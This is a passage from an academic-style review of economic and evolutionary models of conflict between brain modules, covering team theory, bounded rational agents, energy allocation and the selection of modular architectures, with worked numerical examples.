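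We could learn more by weakening the danger module and then waiting. Suppose its push drops from −2 to −0.5. When food and danger are both present, the sum is now 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so the animal goes to the food. If the food module can adjust and serves the whole animal, its push should then fall, perhaps to +0.4. The animal would still go to safe food but would again avoid dangerous food, since 0.4 − 0.5 is negative. A food module that pursues only meals would keep its push at +1, because the animal now reaches food every time. The two kinds of animal would then behave differently, even if they behaved identically before the change.

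This test needs parts that can adjust, and parts of real brains do. *Dennett on the selfish neuron etc* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett describing how the areas of cortex for two sutured digits shrank, then soon grew back to roughly their earlier size once the sutures came out. When people wear a blindfold for eight weeks, their visual cortex starts adapting to touch. Dennett concludes that we should think of individual neurons as "micro-agents". But idle parts that shared one goal would also take on new work, so this evidence doesn't favor conflict over a shared goal. To detect conflict, we would need to find a region that kept resources when the animal would benefit more from using them elsewhere.

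How the parts learn could also help distinguish real conflict from a shared goal. Suppose the food module pushes harder after every missed meal and the danger module pushes harder after every injury. The food module's push rises from +1 to +3, the animal gets hurt, the danger module's push grows to −4, and so on until both pushes reach a physical maximum. If both modules learned from the animal's overall fitness, they would stop adjusting once the animal behaved correctly. Pushes that kept growing without improving behaviour would be hard to explain if the modules shared a goal.

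A separate reward for each part would be even better evidence, because we could identify the opposed objectives before looking at behaviour. Managers in a firm have such rewards. *Content and process* describes how the Carnegie School, a tradition in the study of organisations, sees a firm partly as a system of subunits whose heads have conflicting goals and compete for status and power. A manager can enjoy status and power even when the firm does not benefit.

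Genes can have separate rewards too. Spurrett's *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?* discusses an example from the biologist David Haig, in which Bob can help Maddy, his half-sister through their mother. A gene that Bob inherited from his mother has a one in two chance of also being in Maddy, so it gains if she gains more than twice what Bob loses. The genes he inherited from his father are absent from Maddy and gain nothing when he helps her. If Bob loses 1 unit by helping and Maddy gains 3, the two sets of genes have opposed interests, and we can work this out without observing what Bob does.

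When selection acts on a brain only as a whole, the brain's parts have no such private stake. They are like genes in the older view Spurrett describes, which treats genes as "equal shareholders" in the individual's reproductive success. This strengthens the critic's case by removing the most obvious reason to assign the parts different utilities.

### Opposed lawyers in a good court

Livnat and Pippenger's best reply may be that a part can have an opposed objective without having a private stake. Suppose a court is most likely to reach the right verdict when one lawyer argues for each side. Each lawyer then serves justice best by being one-sided, given that the other is too, so by the critic's reasoning they are a team. But if the prosecutor overlooked a fact that hurt the defendant, a defence lawyer whose goal was justice would mention it, while an ordinary defence lawyer would keep quiet,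 even with nothing to gain from an acquittal.

On this view, a part can serve the whole animal, given what the other parts do, and still have an objective that opposes theirs. We find its objective by asking what it would do if the other parts changed. Describing the parts as a team leaves out this question. That description fits every optimal system, so it would rule out conflict in the best brain before anyone had examined one. It also gives the food module the goal of balancing food against danger, although the module receives no information about danger. "Reach food" is a simpler objective that explains the module's push equally well.

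This reply works better for some systems than for others. A module with fixed wiring, which can send only +1 or nothing, will keep pushing toward food after the danger module fails, but that doesn't prove that it pursues food at the animal's expense. Livnat and Pippenger's result still holds for such a system if its parts meet their definition, but applying the definition then adds little to what we know about the animal from the single rule. The conflict description becomes useful when parts adjust to one another in ways that a shared goal wouldn't explain.

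### Teams with limited communication

Economists have long known that parts can share a goal without being identical. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out the theory of teams in a 1972 book. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. The theory covers how to divide the decisions and information among the members, and which rules they should then follow.

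As Pratt and Zeckhauser explain, team members automatically have an incentive to cooperate, and only the difficulty and cost of passing on information limit their cooperation. A central authority estimates what information the members are likely to observe, then specifies what messages each should send and what actions each should take. In a brain, natural selection would have to do the authority's job by favouring animals whose parts follow good rules.

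As a simple case, suppose one part of an animal sees the value of some food, *x*, and another sees the harm the danger could do, *y*. The two numbers are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The animal gains *x* − *y* if it goes forward and nothing if it stays. If the parts could share everything they see, the animal would go whenever *x* was greater than *y* and would gain 1/6, or about 0.167, on average.

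If each part can send only a yes or a no, one of the best arrangements is for the food part to send a yes when *x* is above 1/3 and for the danger part to send a no when *y* is above 2/3. The animal goes only if both parts send a yes, and it earns 4/27, or about 0.148, on average. In 22% of cases the food part sends a yes and the danger part sends a no, even though they have the same goal. The animal also makes systematic mistakes. For example, if *x* is 0.9 and *y* is 0.7, it stays and misses a gain of 0.2, although its parts together have the information needed to choose correctly.

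The animal does better, earning about 0.156, if the danger part reports whether *y* is above or below 1/2 and the food part makes the decision. The animal then goes if *x* is above 1/4 after a report of low danger, or above 3/4 after a report of high danger. Only one part now sends a message, but the part that decides can use the exact value of *x*.

Team theorists study the same kind of problem in the economy. *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) examines how well messages about prices or demand work when a team must allocate resources before its members have finished adjusting to one another. *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (Arrow and Radner, 1979) compares communication patterns in a team with a manager who distributes resources among many production processes and a local manager for each process. In one pattern, the resource manager has full information,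 while each local manager knows only about their own process. Like the animal's two parts, the local managers can make different decisions because they have different information.

### Specialists with one goal

Team theory often takes the members' jobs as given. But Gottwald and Braun (2018) showed in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* how specialisation can emerge when agents with limited capacity maximise one shared utility.

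Their limit applies to how much an agent can change its behaviour in response to what it sees. Before seeing the situation *w*, the agent has a probability *q*(*a*) of taking each action *a*. Afterwards the probability is *P*(*a*|*w*). The information cost of the change, in bits, is

$$D_{KL} = \sum_a P(a \mid w)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a \mid w)}{q(a)}$$

Each agent can use only a limited number of bits on average. An agent that starts with 24 equally likely answers and always ends with the right one needs log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. An agent that starts with only four needs 2 bits, so a narrower job takes fewer bits to do well.

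Gottwald and Braun illustrate this with a call centre that receives 24 kinds of call, divided into three topics, each with two subcategories of four. The right answer to a call scores 1, an answer meant for another call in the same subcategory scores 0.85, one from the topic's other subcategory scores 0.7, and any other answer scores 0. They gave one agent 1.6 bits, which is just enough to tell the three topics apart, and nine others only 0.1 bits each. In a hierarchy suited to these limits, the first agent sorts calls by topic, three more sort them by subcategory, and six specialists choose from four answers each. A specialist who received only calls from the right subcategory could pick one of its four answers at random and still average about 0.89 per call.

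When the first agent had 1 bit and the second had 0.5, the first could no longer separate the topics reliably, so the best arrangement became two agents sorting calls in parallel and eight answering them.

The agents in these systems don't all maximise the same expression. Each agent's "effective utility" is the expected utility of the final decision minus the information costs of the agents that act after it. If an agent raises its effective utility, net of its own information cost, the score of the whole system also improves. A sorter may lower one specialist's average by sending it the hardest calls, but the specialist has no private reward that would give it a reason to refuse them. Different objectives are therefore not enough to show that the parts are in conflict, because the objectives may all come from one shared goal.

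Gottwald and Braun then compared designs with up to ten agents and three steps on twelve tasks, under 148 sets of limits. The design with two parallel sorters and eight specialists did best overall, though several others came close. The six best designs were all hierarchies, and they ranked almost in order of how specialised their final agents were. In the worst designs, the agents making the final choice could not observe the situation directly. When one agent had much more capacity than the rest, letting it handle everything alone sometimes worked well.

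All these designs had a shared utility, so comparing them doesn't show whether a system with opposed goals would have done better. The caps also covered only the agents' decisions, not the calculation of each agent's effective utility from the probabilities of the whole system, which an algorithm did for them. If a brain also had to do that calculation with its limited computing power, parts with narrower, conflicting objectives might do better.

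### Why two systems might be enough

Psychologists often divide the mind into a fast system that makes many errors and a slow one that is more accurate. People can easily mistake the two for rivals. In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) asked how many systems a mind with limited time should have, and why there would be two "rather than, say, one or 93".

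They answer that additional systems make a mind more flexible, but choosing between them takes time and effort. The best number of systems depends on how variable the environment is and how hard it is to tell which system to use. Under a plausible range of conditions, the best mind has one system that doesn't deliberate and another that deliberates to achieve higher expected accuracy.

In an invented example, a fast system earns a utility of 0.70 in every situation, while a slow one earns 0.90 when there is plenty of time but only 0.45 when the situation is urgent. If half of all situations are urgent, the fast system alone averages 0.70 and the slow one 0.675. A mind that has both and always uses the right one averages 0.80, so having both is worthwhile if choosing between them lowers that average by less than 0.10. If no situation is urgent, the slow system alone is best. Both systems serve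 the same utility, even when they recommend different actions.

### Bold and cautious members of one group

Animals that forage together can also divide their work while sharing one goal. In the model in *Daring few, patient many* (Kim, Kilpatrick and Josić, 2026), group members share all the food they find and everything they learn about current conditions. Each animal goes out to forage if the group's belief that conditions are good exceeds its own threshold.

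In the main version of the model, a trip succeeds with probability 0.8 in good times and 0.2 in bad times, and every trip costs 0.62. If *g* is the probability that times are good, the expected return from a trip is

$$0.8g + 0.2(1-g) - 0.62$$

This is positive only if *g* is above 0.7, so if all the animals maximise their own expected return, they all have a threshold of 0.7. After a run of failures, *g* falls below 0.7 and everyone stays at home. With no new information, *g* then drifts back toward 0.5, since conditions may have changed, but it never reaches 0.7. The group never forages again, even if food becomes plentiful.

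The best group contains a few explorers with lower thresholds. At *g* = 0.5, an explorer expects to lose 0.12 on a trip, but the others can use what it learns to decide when to go out. With the right mix of thresholds, the group sends out exactly as many foragers as an ideal central planner would. In large groups, the number of explorers grows only with the logarithm of group size, so each doubling of the group adds roughly the same number of explorers. Most of the other animals share the threshold of 0.7 and go out together.

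Kim and colleagues found that mixed groups are best under intermediate conditions. Conditions have a 10% chance of switching between good and bad at each step, so the group can never be more than 90% sure which it faces. With the success rates above, all the animals should therefore always go if a trip takes less than 0.26 units of effort, and always stay if it takes more than 0.74. Very rapid change also favours uniform groups, because what the explorers learn is soon out of date.

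In this model, a bold animal sets out while the others stay behind because that difference is best for the group, though an observer might think they wanted different things. The differences don't need to be permanent. Kim and colleagues proved that in large groups, identical animals that decide at random whether to go can come close to the best possible performance. For instance, if a group of 100 needs five explorers, each animal could go with a probability of 5%. About three times in four, between three and seven would go.

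Specialists that start with a shared goal may not keep it. Spurrett doubts that conflict between genes produces agents in the mind that represent the mother's and father's genes. But he finds it plausible that such genes could exploit an existing division of labour and turn some of the brain's subsystems into proxies for their own interests. That conflict would be between genes, unlike the kind Livnat and Pippenger describe.

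## Do limits on energy and information inside the brain also produce conflict?

A brain may have enough neurons for a task but too little energy to run them all at full strength, or too few connections to carry what one region detects to another. Economists have modelled both shortages with tools they first developed for firms. In these models, a principal, which stands for natural selection or a coordinating centre, sets the rules for the brain's parts, which are agents with information the principal lacks. Most of the models assume that the parts have opposed objectives, so they can't explain where the conflict came from, but one model derives the conflict instead of assuming it.

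### Sharing a fixed supply of energy

Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2014), in *Resource Allocation in the Brain*, model a person who does three tasks at once, for example lifting a box while reading a sign and listening to a friend. A separate brain system performs each task and needs a certain amount of energy to do it perfectly. A coordinator divides a fixed supply of energy among the systems to maximize their total performance.

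Energy is also scarce in real brains. A 2011 version of the paper cites estimates that the brain uses 20% of the body's energy at rest, most of it for sending signals. Neurons can't store glucose, their normal fuel, so they depend on the blood to supply it.

The coordinator knows how much energy lifting needs, but only the reading system knows what reading needs, and only the listening system knows what listening needs. Each system cares only about its own task, so it will take any energy it can use, however badly another system needs it.

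One of the paper's examples, rescaled to convenient numbers, has a supply of 20 units. Lifting could use all 20. Reading and listening each need between 0 and 10, with every amount equally likely. If a task gets less than it needs, the loss is the square of the shortfall, and all three tasks matter equally.

If the coordinator knew every need, it would spread the shortage evenly. Suppose reading needs 5 units, listening needs 9 and lifting needs 20. The total is 34, but the supply is 20, so each system should go short by a third of the missing 14 units, or about 4.67. Reading then gets only 0.33 units, listening gets 4.33 and lifting gets 15.33. But if the coordinator had to rely on requests, the reading system could request 9 units instead of 5. The apparent shortage would rise to 18, each request would be cut by 6, and reading would receive 3 units.

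Alonso and colleagues look for the best rule that leaves no system with a reason to exaggerate, whatever the others do. They prove that the rule must give each system what it requests, up to a cap that depends only on the other system's request. Asking for too much gains nothing, because a system's own request can't raise its cap.

To find the caps in the example, suppose that listening needs only a little, $\theta_L$, and gets all of it. The coordinator must choose a cap $c$ for reading. Raising the cap slightly matters only if reading needs more than $c$. In that case its need is on average halfway between $c$ and 10, so its average shortfall is $(10-c)/2$. The extra energy comes from lifting, whose shortfall is everything the other two systems receive, $c + \theta_L$. Since losses are squares, the next unit does most good where the shortfall is largest, and the best cap makes the two shortfalls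 equal:

$$\frac{10-c}{2} = c + \theta_L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{10 - 2\theta_L}{3}$$

If listening needs 1 unit, the cap on reading is 8/3, or about 2.67. When both systems are at their caps, lifting is short by $2c$, and the condition becomes $(10-c)/2 = 2c$, so $c = 2$. Each of the two systems is therefore guaranteed 2 units, and it can get more only if the other needs less than 2.

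When reading needs 5 units and listening needs 9, each now gets 2 and lifting gets 16. The total loss is 9 + 49 + 16 = 74, compared with about 65 if the coordinator had known the needs. Averaged over all possible needs, the loss is about 47 with the caps and 40 with full knowledge. Cruder rules produce much larger losses. The average would be 64 if reading always got the full amount it requested and the coordinator divided the rest as well as it could, and 67 if lifting got the whole supply.

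The caps also change which tasks go well. A reading task that needs no more than 2 units of energy gets all it needs, so the person does it perfectly. A coordinator with full knowledge would have given it less, because some of that energy would do more good elsewhere.

### How neurons could follow the rule

A coordinator can treat neurons' energy use as a request for more. Alonso and colleagues show that a procedure called "grab until satiated" gives exactly the same result as the best caps. The coordinator sends energy to all three systems at fixed rates, and each system uses what arrives until its work is done. When a system stops using energy, the coordinator redirects that system's share.

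Suppose in the example that one unit of energy arrives at each of 20 moments. The coordinator starts by sending 0.1 of each unit to reading, 0.1 to listening and 0.8 to lifting. If none of them stops early, reading and listening end up with 2 units each. If listening needs only 1 unit, it stops after 10 moments. Reading has also received 1 unit by then, and its cap is now 2.67, so for the remaining 10 moments the coordinator sends about 0.17 of each unit to reading and the other 0.83 to lifting.

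Each system only needs a signal of whether one more unit of energy would help. It doesn't need information about the other systems, or even about how much energy it will need in total. The coordinator's task is harder. Alonso and colleagues suggest that some regions of the lateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, do the coordinating. These regions are more active when people do two tasks together than when they do them one after the other. Alonso and colleagues add that the model would still apply if another part of the brain did the coordinating.

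Reading and listening are in conflict under the definition used for the 2006 result. Suppose both need 5 units but reading requests none, although it would have no reason to do this under the best rule. Listening is then capped at 10/3, or about 3.33 units. If reading requests 2 units instead, it benefits, but the cap on listening drops to 2.

### A rivalry that the model takes for granted

The energy limit contributes to this conflict by making the three systems' separate objectives compete. If there were enough energy for all of them, each system could take all it needed without hurting another. But scarcity doesn't explain why the reading system's only objective is reading. Alonso and colleagues take that assumption from neuroscience, on the grounds that a neuron responds to particular features of its surroundings and keeps firing while it detects them. They say they take the brain's architecture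 as given and don't try to explain how it evolved.

In their model, systems with a shared goal would do at least as well as rival systems. If the reading system's goal covered all three tasks, it could report its needs accurately, and the coordinator could reach the average loss of 40. Even if the systems could communicate only by using energy, those with a shared goal could follow the same "grab until satiated" procedure and lose no more than the rivals do.

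Another draft of *Resource Allocation in the Brain* answers the objection that it would be more efficient for every part to pursue the common good. One reply is that a shared goal would take more wiring or more sophisticated parts, because a system would have to signal its needs to the coordinator or compute when its energy would do more good elsewhere. This is close to the argument from limits on circuit size, and the draft cites Livnat and Pippenger. The reply could well be right, but the model doesn't account for the burden of wiring, so we can't tell whether a team's better use of energy, worth about 7 points in the example, would make up for the extra connections.

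They also appeal to neural Darwinism, the theory that groups of neurons compete for stimulation and reward. Like Trivers's explanation from genes, this theory gives the brain's parts their own interests, so it doesn't address the original puzzle.

The draft's remaining argument is about behaviour. If reading was hard a moment ago, the coordinator expects it to be hard again and raises the cap on reading, so a person who switches to a hard listening task does badly at first. According to the draft, a model with common objectives would not produce this inertia. That is true if team members can tell the coordinator everything. But if they can send only a yes or a no, the coordinator must also rely on its expectations, which experience would change. Inertia is therefore better evidence of private information than of rivalry.

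*The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008), an earlier paper by two of the same economists, models a different kind of rivalry, between two brain systems. It assumes three sources of conflict: one system has information that the other lacks, they look different distances ahead, and some rewards have an exaggerated pull. When the conflict comes from information and time horizons, the less informed system does best to impose a rule that the 2006 working paper states as "work more today if you want to consume more today". The informed system, which focuses on the present, accepts the extra work only when it values consumption highly, so its choice reveals its information. When the conflict comes from information and exaggerated rewards, a simple cap on consumption is best.

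The difference in information isn't a conflict under the definition used here, because members of a team can know different things, though Brocas and Carrillo count it as a conflict in its own right. The opposed objectives in their model come from two of its assumptions, the time horizons and the exaggerated rewards.

### When the best design is a biased part

Jimenez-Gomez (2023), in *The Evolution of Self-Control in the Brain*, tries to explain where such objectives come from and why evolution hasn't given people perfect self-control, even though those who have more of it tend to be healthier and better educated. In the model, natural selection does best by giving one part of the mind a goal that differs from genetic fitness, then limiting how often that part gets its way.

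The model has three players. The principal stands for the genes, which natural selection shapes to leave as many healthy descendants as possible. System 1 is automatic and carries out actions. System 2 is conscious and deliberate. The person meets $K$ opportunities to cheat, such as a chance of sex that would break a rule of their group. Cheating on one of these occasions adds $y_1$ to fitness, and respecting the norm adds $y_2$. The two values are independent, so the best choice is to respect the norm whenever

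$$y_2 \geq y_1$$

Neither system can make this comparison alone. System 1 and the principal observe $y_1$, which depends on things like hormones and subtle signs of a partner's health. They can't observe $y_2$, because social norms change too fast for genes to adapt to them. System 2 understands the norms and observes $y_2$, but not $y_1$.

On each occasion, System 2 sends System 1 a message $m$, a number that represents how much self-control System 2 exerts. In the simplest version, System 1 treats $m$ as the value of the norm and respects the norm if $m$ is greater than $y_1$. The principal can't send instructions for each occasion, but in advance it chooses System 2's utility function and sets a budget $B$ that the average of the $K$ messages can't exceed.

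System 2's utility can depend on $y_2$ and on what the person does, but not on $y_1$. We can set its utility from cheating to zero and write $v(y_2)$ for its utility from respecting the norm. If $F(m)$ is the probability that $y_1$ is below $m$, System 2 chooses its messages to solve

$$\max_{m_1,\dots,m_K} \; \sum_{i=1}^{K} F(m_i)\,v(y_{2,i}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} m_i \leq B$$

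Jimenez-Gomez proves that the best choices for the principal, when $K$ is large, are

$$v(y_2) = \frac{1}{f(y_2)}, \qquad B = E[y_2]$$

where $f$ is the probability density of $y_1$, which the model assumes falls as $y_1$ rises. This $v$ is always positive, so System 2 would like the person to respect the norm every time, even when cheating would add more to fitness. It also rises with $y_2$, so System 2 cares most about the occasions when the norm matters most. The bias makes System 2 an advocate for the norm, and the budget forces it to choose its cases.

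Jimenez-Gomez compares this to a school where every teacher wants to give high marks. The head teacher doesn't know which pupils deserve an A, but can limit how many A grades each teacher awards. The teachers will then give them to their best pupils, so the head teacher learns who those pupils are.

### Four chances to cheat

The exponential distribution satisfies the model's conditions and makes the calculation short. Let $y_1$ be exponential with an average of 1, so that $f(y_1) = e^{-y_1}$, and let $y_2$ be equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 2. Then $v(y_2) = e^{y_2}$ and $B = 1.5$.

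System 2 spends its budget best when a little more self-control would be worth the same on every occasion. That value is $f(m)\,v(y_2) = e^{y_2 - m}$, so the gap between $y_2$ and $m$ must be the same each time. If $\bar{y}_2$ is the average value of the norm over the $K$ occasions, each message is

$$m_i = y_{2,i} + B - \bar{y}_2$$

Suppose the norm is 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 1.9 on four occasions. The average is 1.55, slightly over the budget, so every message is 0.05 too low.

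| Value of norm, $y_2$ | Message, $m$ | Value of cheating, $y_1$ | What the person does | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.40 | respects norm | respect norm |
| 1.40 | 1.35 | 2.20 | cheats | cheat |
| 1.80 | 1.75 | 1.77 | cheats | respect norm |
| 1.90 | 1.85 | 0.90 | respects norm | respect norm |

The person makes one mistake, on the third occasion, which lowers fitness by only 0.03 units. On the second occasion, the person does what is best for the genes and System 2 loses. A message above 2.2 would have secured the norm, worth $e^{1.4}$ (about 4.1) to System 2, but lowered fitness by 0.8. This is a conflict under the 2006 definition because System 2 could gain by making System 1 worse off if it had spare budget.

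The number of occasions matters because, under a budget, System 2 can tell System 1 only how one occasion compares with the others. With a single occasion, System 2 would send 1.5 whatever it saw, and System 1 would learn nothing. With a hundred occasions, $\bar{y}_2$ is typically within about 0.03 of 1.5, so each message is almost exactly the true value of the norm.

Jimenez-Gomez states the result in a stronger form, that the probability of getting all $K$ choices right approaches 1. That isn't true in this example, where the expected number of mistakes rises from about 0.5 in a hundred choices to about 5 in ten thousand. But the mistakes happen only when the two options are almost equally good, and each mistake reduces fitness less as the messages become more accurate. The total loss of fitness stays at about 0.01 whether there are a hundred choices or ten thousand, so the loss per choice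 still approaches zero.

A person who always respected the norm would average 1.5 units of fitness per occasion, and one who always cheated would average 1. The ideal is about 1.73, and the biased, budgeted System 2 approaches this as $K$ grows. Without the budget, System 2 would send enormous messages and the person would average 1.5 again, so the bias is useful only together with a limit on self-control.

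This calculation assumes that temptations arrive all at once, which they usually don't. Jimenez-Gomez also considers a System 2 that meets them one at a time, sends the true value of the norm on each occasion and stops when the budget runs out. With a hundred occasions in the example, the budget would run out early about half the time, usually in the last few. System 2's average payoff still approaches what it would get by planning everything in advance.

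It is uncertain whether people have such a budget. Psychologists once thought they had good evidence that self-control weakens with use, but Jimenez-Gomez reports that a 2014 meta-analysis estimated the effect at zero and that several attempts to replicate the experiments failed. A later replication found a small effect.

### What System 2 is not allowed to want

The conflict in this model depends on the assumption that System 2's utility can't include $y_1$. Suppose instead that System 2's utility is the fitness the person actually gains, which is $y_1$ after cheating and $y_2$ after respecting the norm. System 2 still can't observe $y_1$ before it sends its message, but raising $m$ slightly changes the action only when $y_1$ is almost equal to $m$. In that case the person gains $y_2$ and gives up about $m$, so raising the message is worthwhile until $m = y_2$. System 2 therefore reports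 $y_2$ exactly, with no bias and no budget, even if there is only one occasion.

So the conflict comes from the restriction on System 2's goal, not from private information alone. Each system in this team knows something the other doesn't, and the message can already carry everything System 1 needs to learn.

With the restriction in place, the obvious unbiased goal is $y_2$ minus the average value of cheating, which is 1 in the example. Because $y_2$ is never below 1, System 2 would always favour the norm, and fitness without a budget would be only 1.5. Adding a budget wouldn't fix this. If the norm were worth 1.1 on one occasion and 1.9 on another, this System 2 would value them at 0.1 and 0.9 and send messages of about 0.4 and 2.6, so System 1 would cheat too often on the first and too seldom on the second. The biased utility, $e^{y_2}$, produces messages of exactly 1.1 and 1.9. Here a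 conflicting part does better than the simplest part that tries to share the genes' goal, as must be the case for Livnat and Pippenger's argument to hold.

There is another way round the restriction, which the model leaves out. System 2's utility depends on the action and on $y_2$, but not on how much self-control it exerts. People usually find self-control unpleasant, and the genes could set how unpleasant it is. Let the cost of a message $m$ be the average gain from cheating that the message makes the person give up:

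$$c(m) = \int_0^m t\,f(t)\,dt$$

A message of 1.5, for example, would lower System 2's utility by about 0.44. If System 2 gets utility $y_2$ from respecting the norm and loses $c(m)$ by sending the message, its expected utility is $F(m)\,y_2 - c(m)$. This equals the person's expected fitness minus a constant, so System 2 again does best by sending $m = y_2$. Setting $c(m)$ requires information only about how large the gains from cheating usually are, which the model already assumes the genes contain. A suitable loss of utility from effort would therefore remove the need for conflict without putting $y_1$ into System 2's utility.

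Jimenez-Gomez defends the restriction with evidence that the brain consists of modules that don't share all their information. As human brains grew, connections between distant regions required more resources, which favoured local wiring. People are also unaware of many of their own mental processes. But a signal can affect what a person wants without their being aware of it. Food tastes better to someone who is hungry, even if they know nothing about the hormones involved. If the body can adjust the pleasure of eating in this way, it could presumably do something similar for $y_1$, at least roughly.

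The restriction is easier to defend by arguing that removing it would lower fitness than by arguing that removing it is impossible. Including $y_1$ in System 2's goal might take extra wiring, and tuning the cost of effort might take extra machinery. If these additions lower fitness more than they raise it, the biased System 2 is the best design available. Jimenez-Gomez cites Livnat and Pippenger in support of a brain made of conflicting modules, but the model doesn't include the fitness lost to wiring. It also gives the principal the best utility function without explaining how mutation and selection would find it.

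Of the models that rest on energy or private information, only Jimenez-Gomez's supports the claim that a limit can create conflict in a mind with a single purpose. In that model, the conflict comes from a limit on which goals a part can have. Alonso and colleagues show how to share scarce energy among systems that are already selfish, and Brocas and Carrillo show how to restrain a system that already wants too much. Both explain how a brain could manage inner conflict, but their explanations would work equally well whatever caused it.

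## Would natural selection favour a divided mind over a unified one?

Evolution does not always produce the best brain that a resource limit allows. Bounded optimality ranks decision systems by how well they work when intact, but animals build their brains from inherited genes, and genes mutate. Suppose an animal with brain A has 2 offspring on average, and mutations kill 1% of them by ruining their brains. Its line grows by a factor of 1.98 per generation. An animal with brain B has only 1.99 offspring on average, but mutations never affect how its brain works. B's line will outnumber A's, although A is the better brain when intact. Changing conditions can have a similar effect, because a brain perfect for this century's climate may be poor for the next century's.

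The economists Bisin and Iantchev (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, asked whether these pressures could favour a mind whose parts disagree.

### Three modules, wired two ways

Both designs in their model have three modules. In the unified design, every module connects directly to the other two, and together they produce one action. In the divided design, two advisory modules have no direct connection to each other. Each recommends an action to a third, motivational module, which has a preferred action of its own and carries out whichever recommendation is closer to it. If the advisers recommend $a_1$ and $a_2$, the motivational module prefers $a_m$, and $w$ measures the distance between two actions, the animal does

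$$a^* = \operatorname{argmin}_{a \in \{a_1,\, a_2\}} \; w(a, a_m)$$

where "argmin" means the choice that makes the quantity after it as small as possible.

Without mutations, both designs take the best action. In each period, a harmful mutation occurs with probability *q*, and a reversal of an earlier mutation occurs with probability *r*. Bisin and Iantchev assume that *r* is no larger than *q*, because there are more ways to damage a brain than to repair one. Offspring inherit the mutations, and an animal with too many of them dies.

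A mutation is influential if it changes what the animal does and neutral if it doesn't. In the unified design, every mutation is influential by assumption. For the divided design, suppose an animal should forage for 4 hours a day and each mutation adds an hour to the policy of the module it hits.

| Mutations | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Motivational module | Divided animal forages | Unified animal forages |
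|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| one in adviser 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| one in motivational module | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| two in adviser 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| one in each adviser | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| one in adviser 1, one in motivational module | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

No single mutation changes what the divided animal does. If adviser 1 goes wrong, the motivational module prefers adviser 2, and if the motivational module goes wrong, both advisers still recommend 4 hours. Much as in a majority vote, at least two of the three modules must go wrong before behaviour suffers. After a first mutation, the second has a one in three chance of hitting the same module and doing no harm.

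### A real advantage, but a small one

Bisin and Iantchev's first proposition is that in a stable environment, a population with the divided design always has the higher long-run growth rate, even if both designs use the same amount of energy. For each design, they construct a matrix showing how many offspring of each type an animal of each type contributes to the next generation. The mutation rates are the same in both matrices, but every entry in the divided design's matrix is at least as large as the matching entry in the other, and some are larger. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about such matrices, the population with the divided design must grow faster.

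The proposition doesn't specify how much faster the divided population grows. In a worked example, Bisin and Iantchev give an animal with no influential mutations 1.03 offspring and multiply this by 0.98 for each influential mutation. Mutations and reversals each have a probability of 0.0001 per generation, and a fifth mutation is fatal. If we apply the same numbers to the unified design, its growth depends on its unmutated animals, which lose one in 10,000 of their offspring to mutation. The divided population loses only about 0.31 in 10,000, because many of its mutations are harmless. It therefore grows about 0.007% faster per generation, and would take roughly 10,000 generations to double its numbers relative to the unified population. Any disadvantage of the divided design larger than 0.007% per generation would outweigh this lead.

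The lead also depends on reversals. If reversals were a hundred times rarer than harmful mutations, the lead would shrink to about a sixth of that size. With no reversals, the two long-run growth rates would be equal, because a harmless mutation in one adviser still uses up the animal's protection against the next mutation, and its descendants would never get that protection back.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that every mutation changes a unified mind's behaviour. Bisin and Iantchev infer this from the fact that each module influences the others, so a change anywhere can affect the result. But a densely connected network can still produce the same action after a small change. In the example with rare reversals, the unified population would pull ahead if more than about 12% of its mutations had no effect on behaviour. If the same share of mutations within the divided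 population's modules also had no effect, the divided population would keep a smaller lead.

The comparison also gives both minds three modules. In a stable environment, a single module with the right policy would be enough. Being smaller, it would have perhaps a third as many mutations and lose about 0.33 in 10,000 offspring to them. That nearly matches the divided design, and if reversals were rare, the single module would do better. The theorem therefore supports division only if an animal already has three modules' worth of brain or needs three modules for something else.

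The protection comes from having spare copies of the same policy, but the parts of a brain often do different jobs. Bisin and Iantchev describe a simulation by Cangelosi, Parisi and Nolfi in which artificial organisms had to eat when hungry and drink when thirsty. The best evolved networks had a motivational module that switched on either a food module or a water module. Bisin and Iantchev propose that their theorem explains why such hierarchies survive. But if a mutation ruined the food module, the water module couldn't take over, so these organisms would lack the protection that the theorem relies on.

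The model also assumes that animals mate with their own type. According to Bisin and Iantchev, their results still hold under random mating if the divided design's fertility, multiplied by the share of fathers with no mutations, exceeds the unified design's fertility. The worked example doesn't meet this condition, because only about half of the population is free of mutations. The result might still hold there, but they haven't proved it.

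### Conflict as harmless damage

After many generations in the stable environment, the modules of many divided animals disagree, but only about one animal in a thousand behaves wrongly. About 47% of the animals have internal conflict, according to the right eigenvector of Bisin and Iantchev's matrix, which gives each type's share of the population. Bisin and Iantchev report 63%, but that figure comes from the left eigenvector, which measures how much each type contributes to future generations. The 47% includes some animals in which only the motivational module has changed. The two advisers disagree in about 31% of the population.

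Selection favours the divided design here because it tolerates mutations, but it doesn't favour the disagreement itself. An animal whose modules all agree does just as well today and is better protected against the next mutation. The conflict builds up because it is harmless. *Higher level constructive neutral evolution* (Brunet, 2022) discusses a broader theory of this kind, in which evolution can make a system more complex without making it fitter.

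### When conditions change

Bisin and Iantchev next let the environment switch between two states. They assume that the unified mind notices the change and adjusts, while the divided mind is too imprecise to notice. However, the divided mind uses less energy because it has fewer connections to maintain. They prove that the divided design still grows faster if its precision is above a critical value, but that the unified design grows faster if the divided one is imprecise enough.

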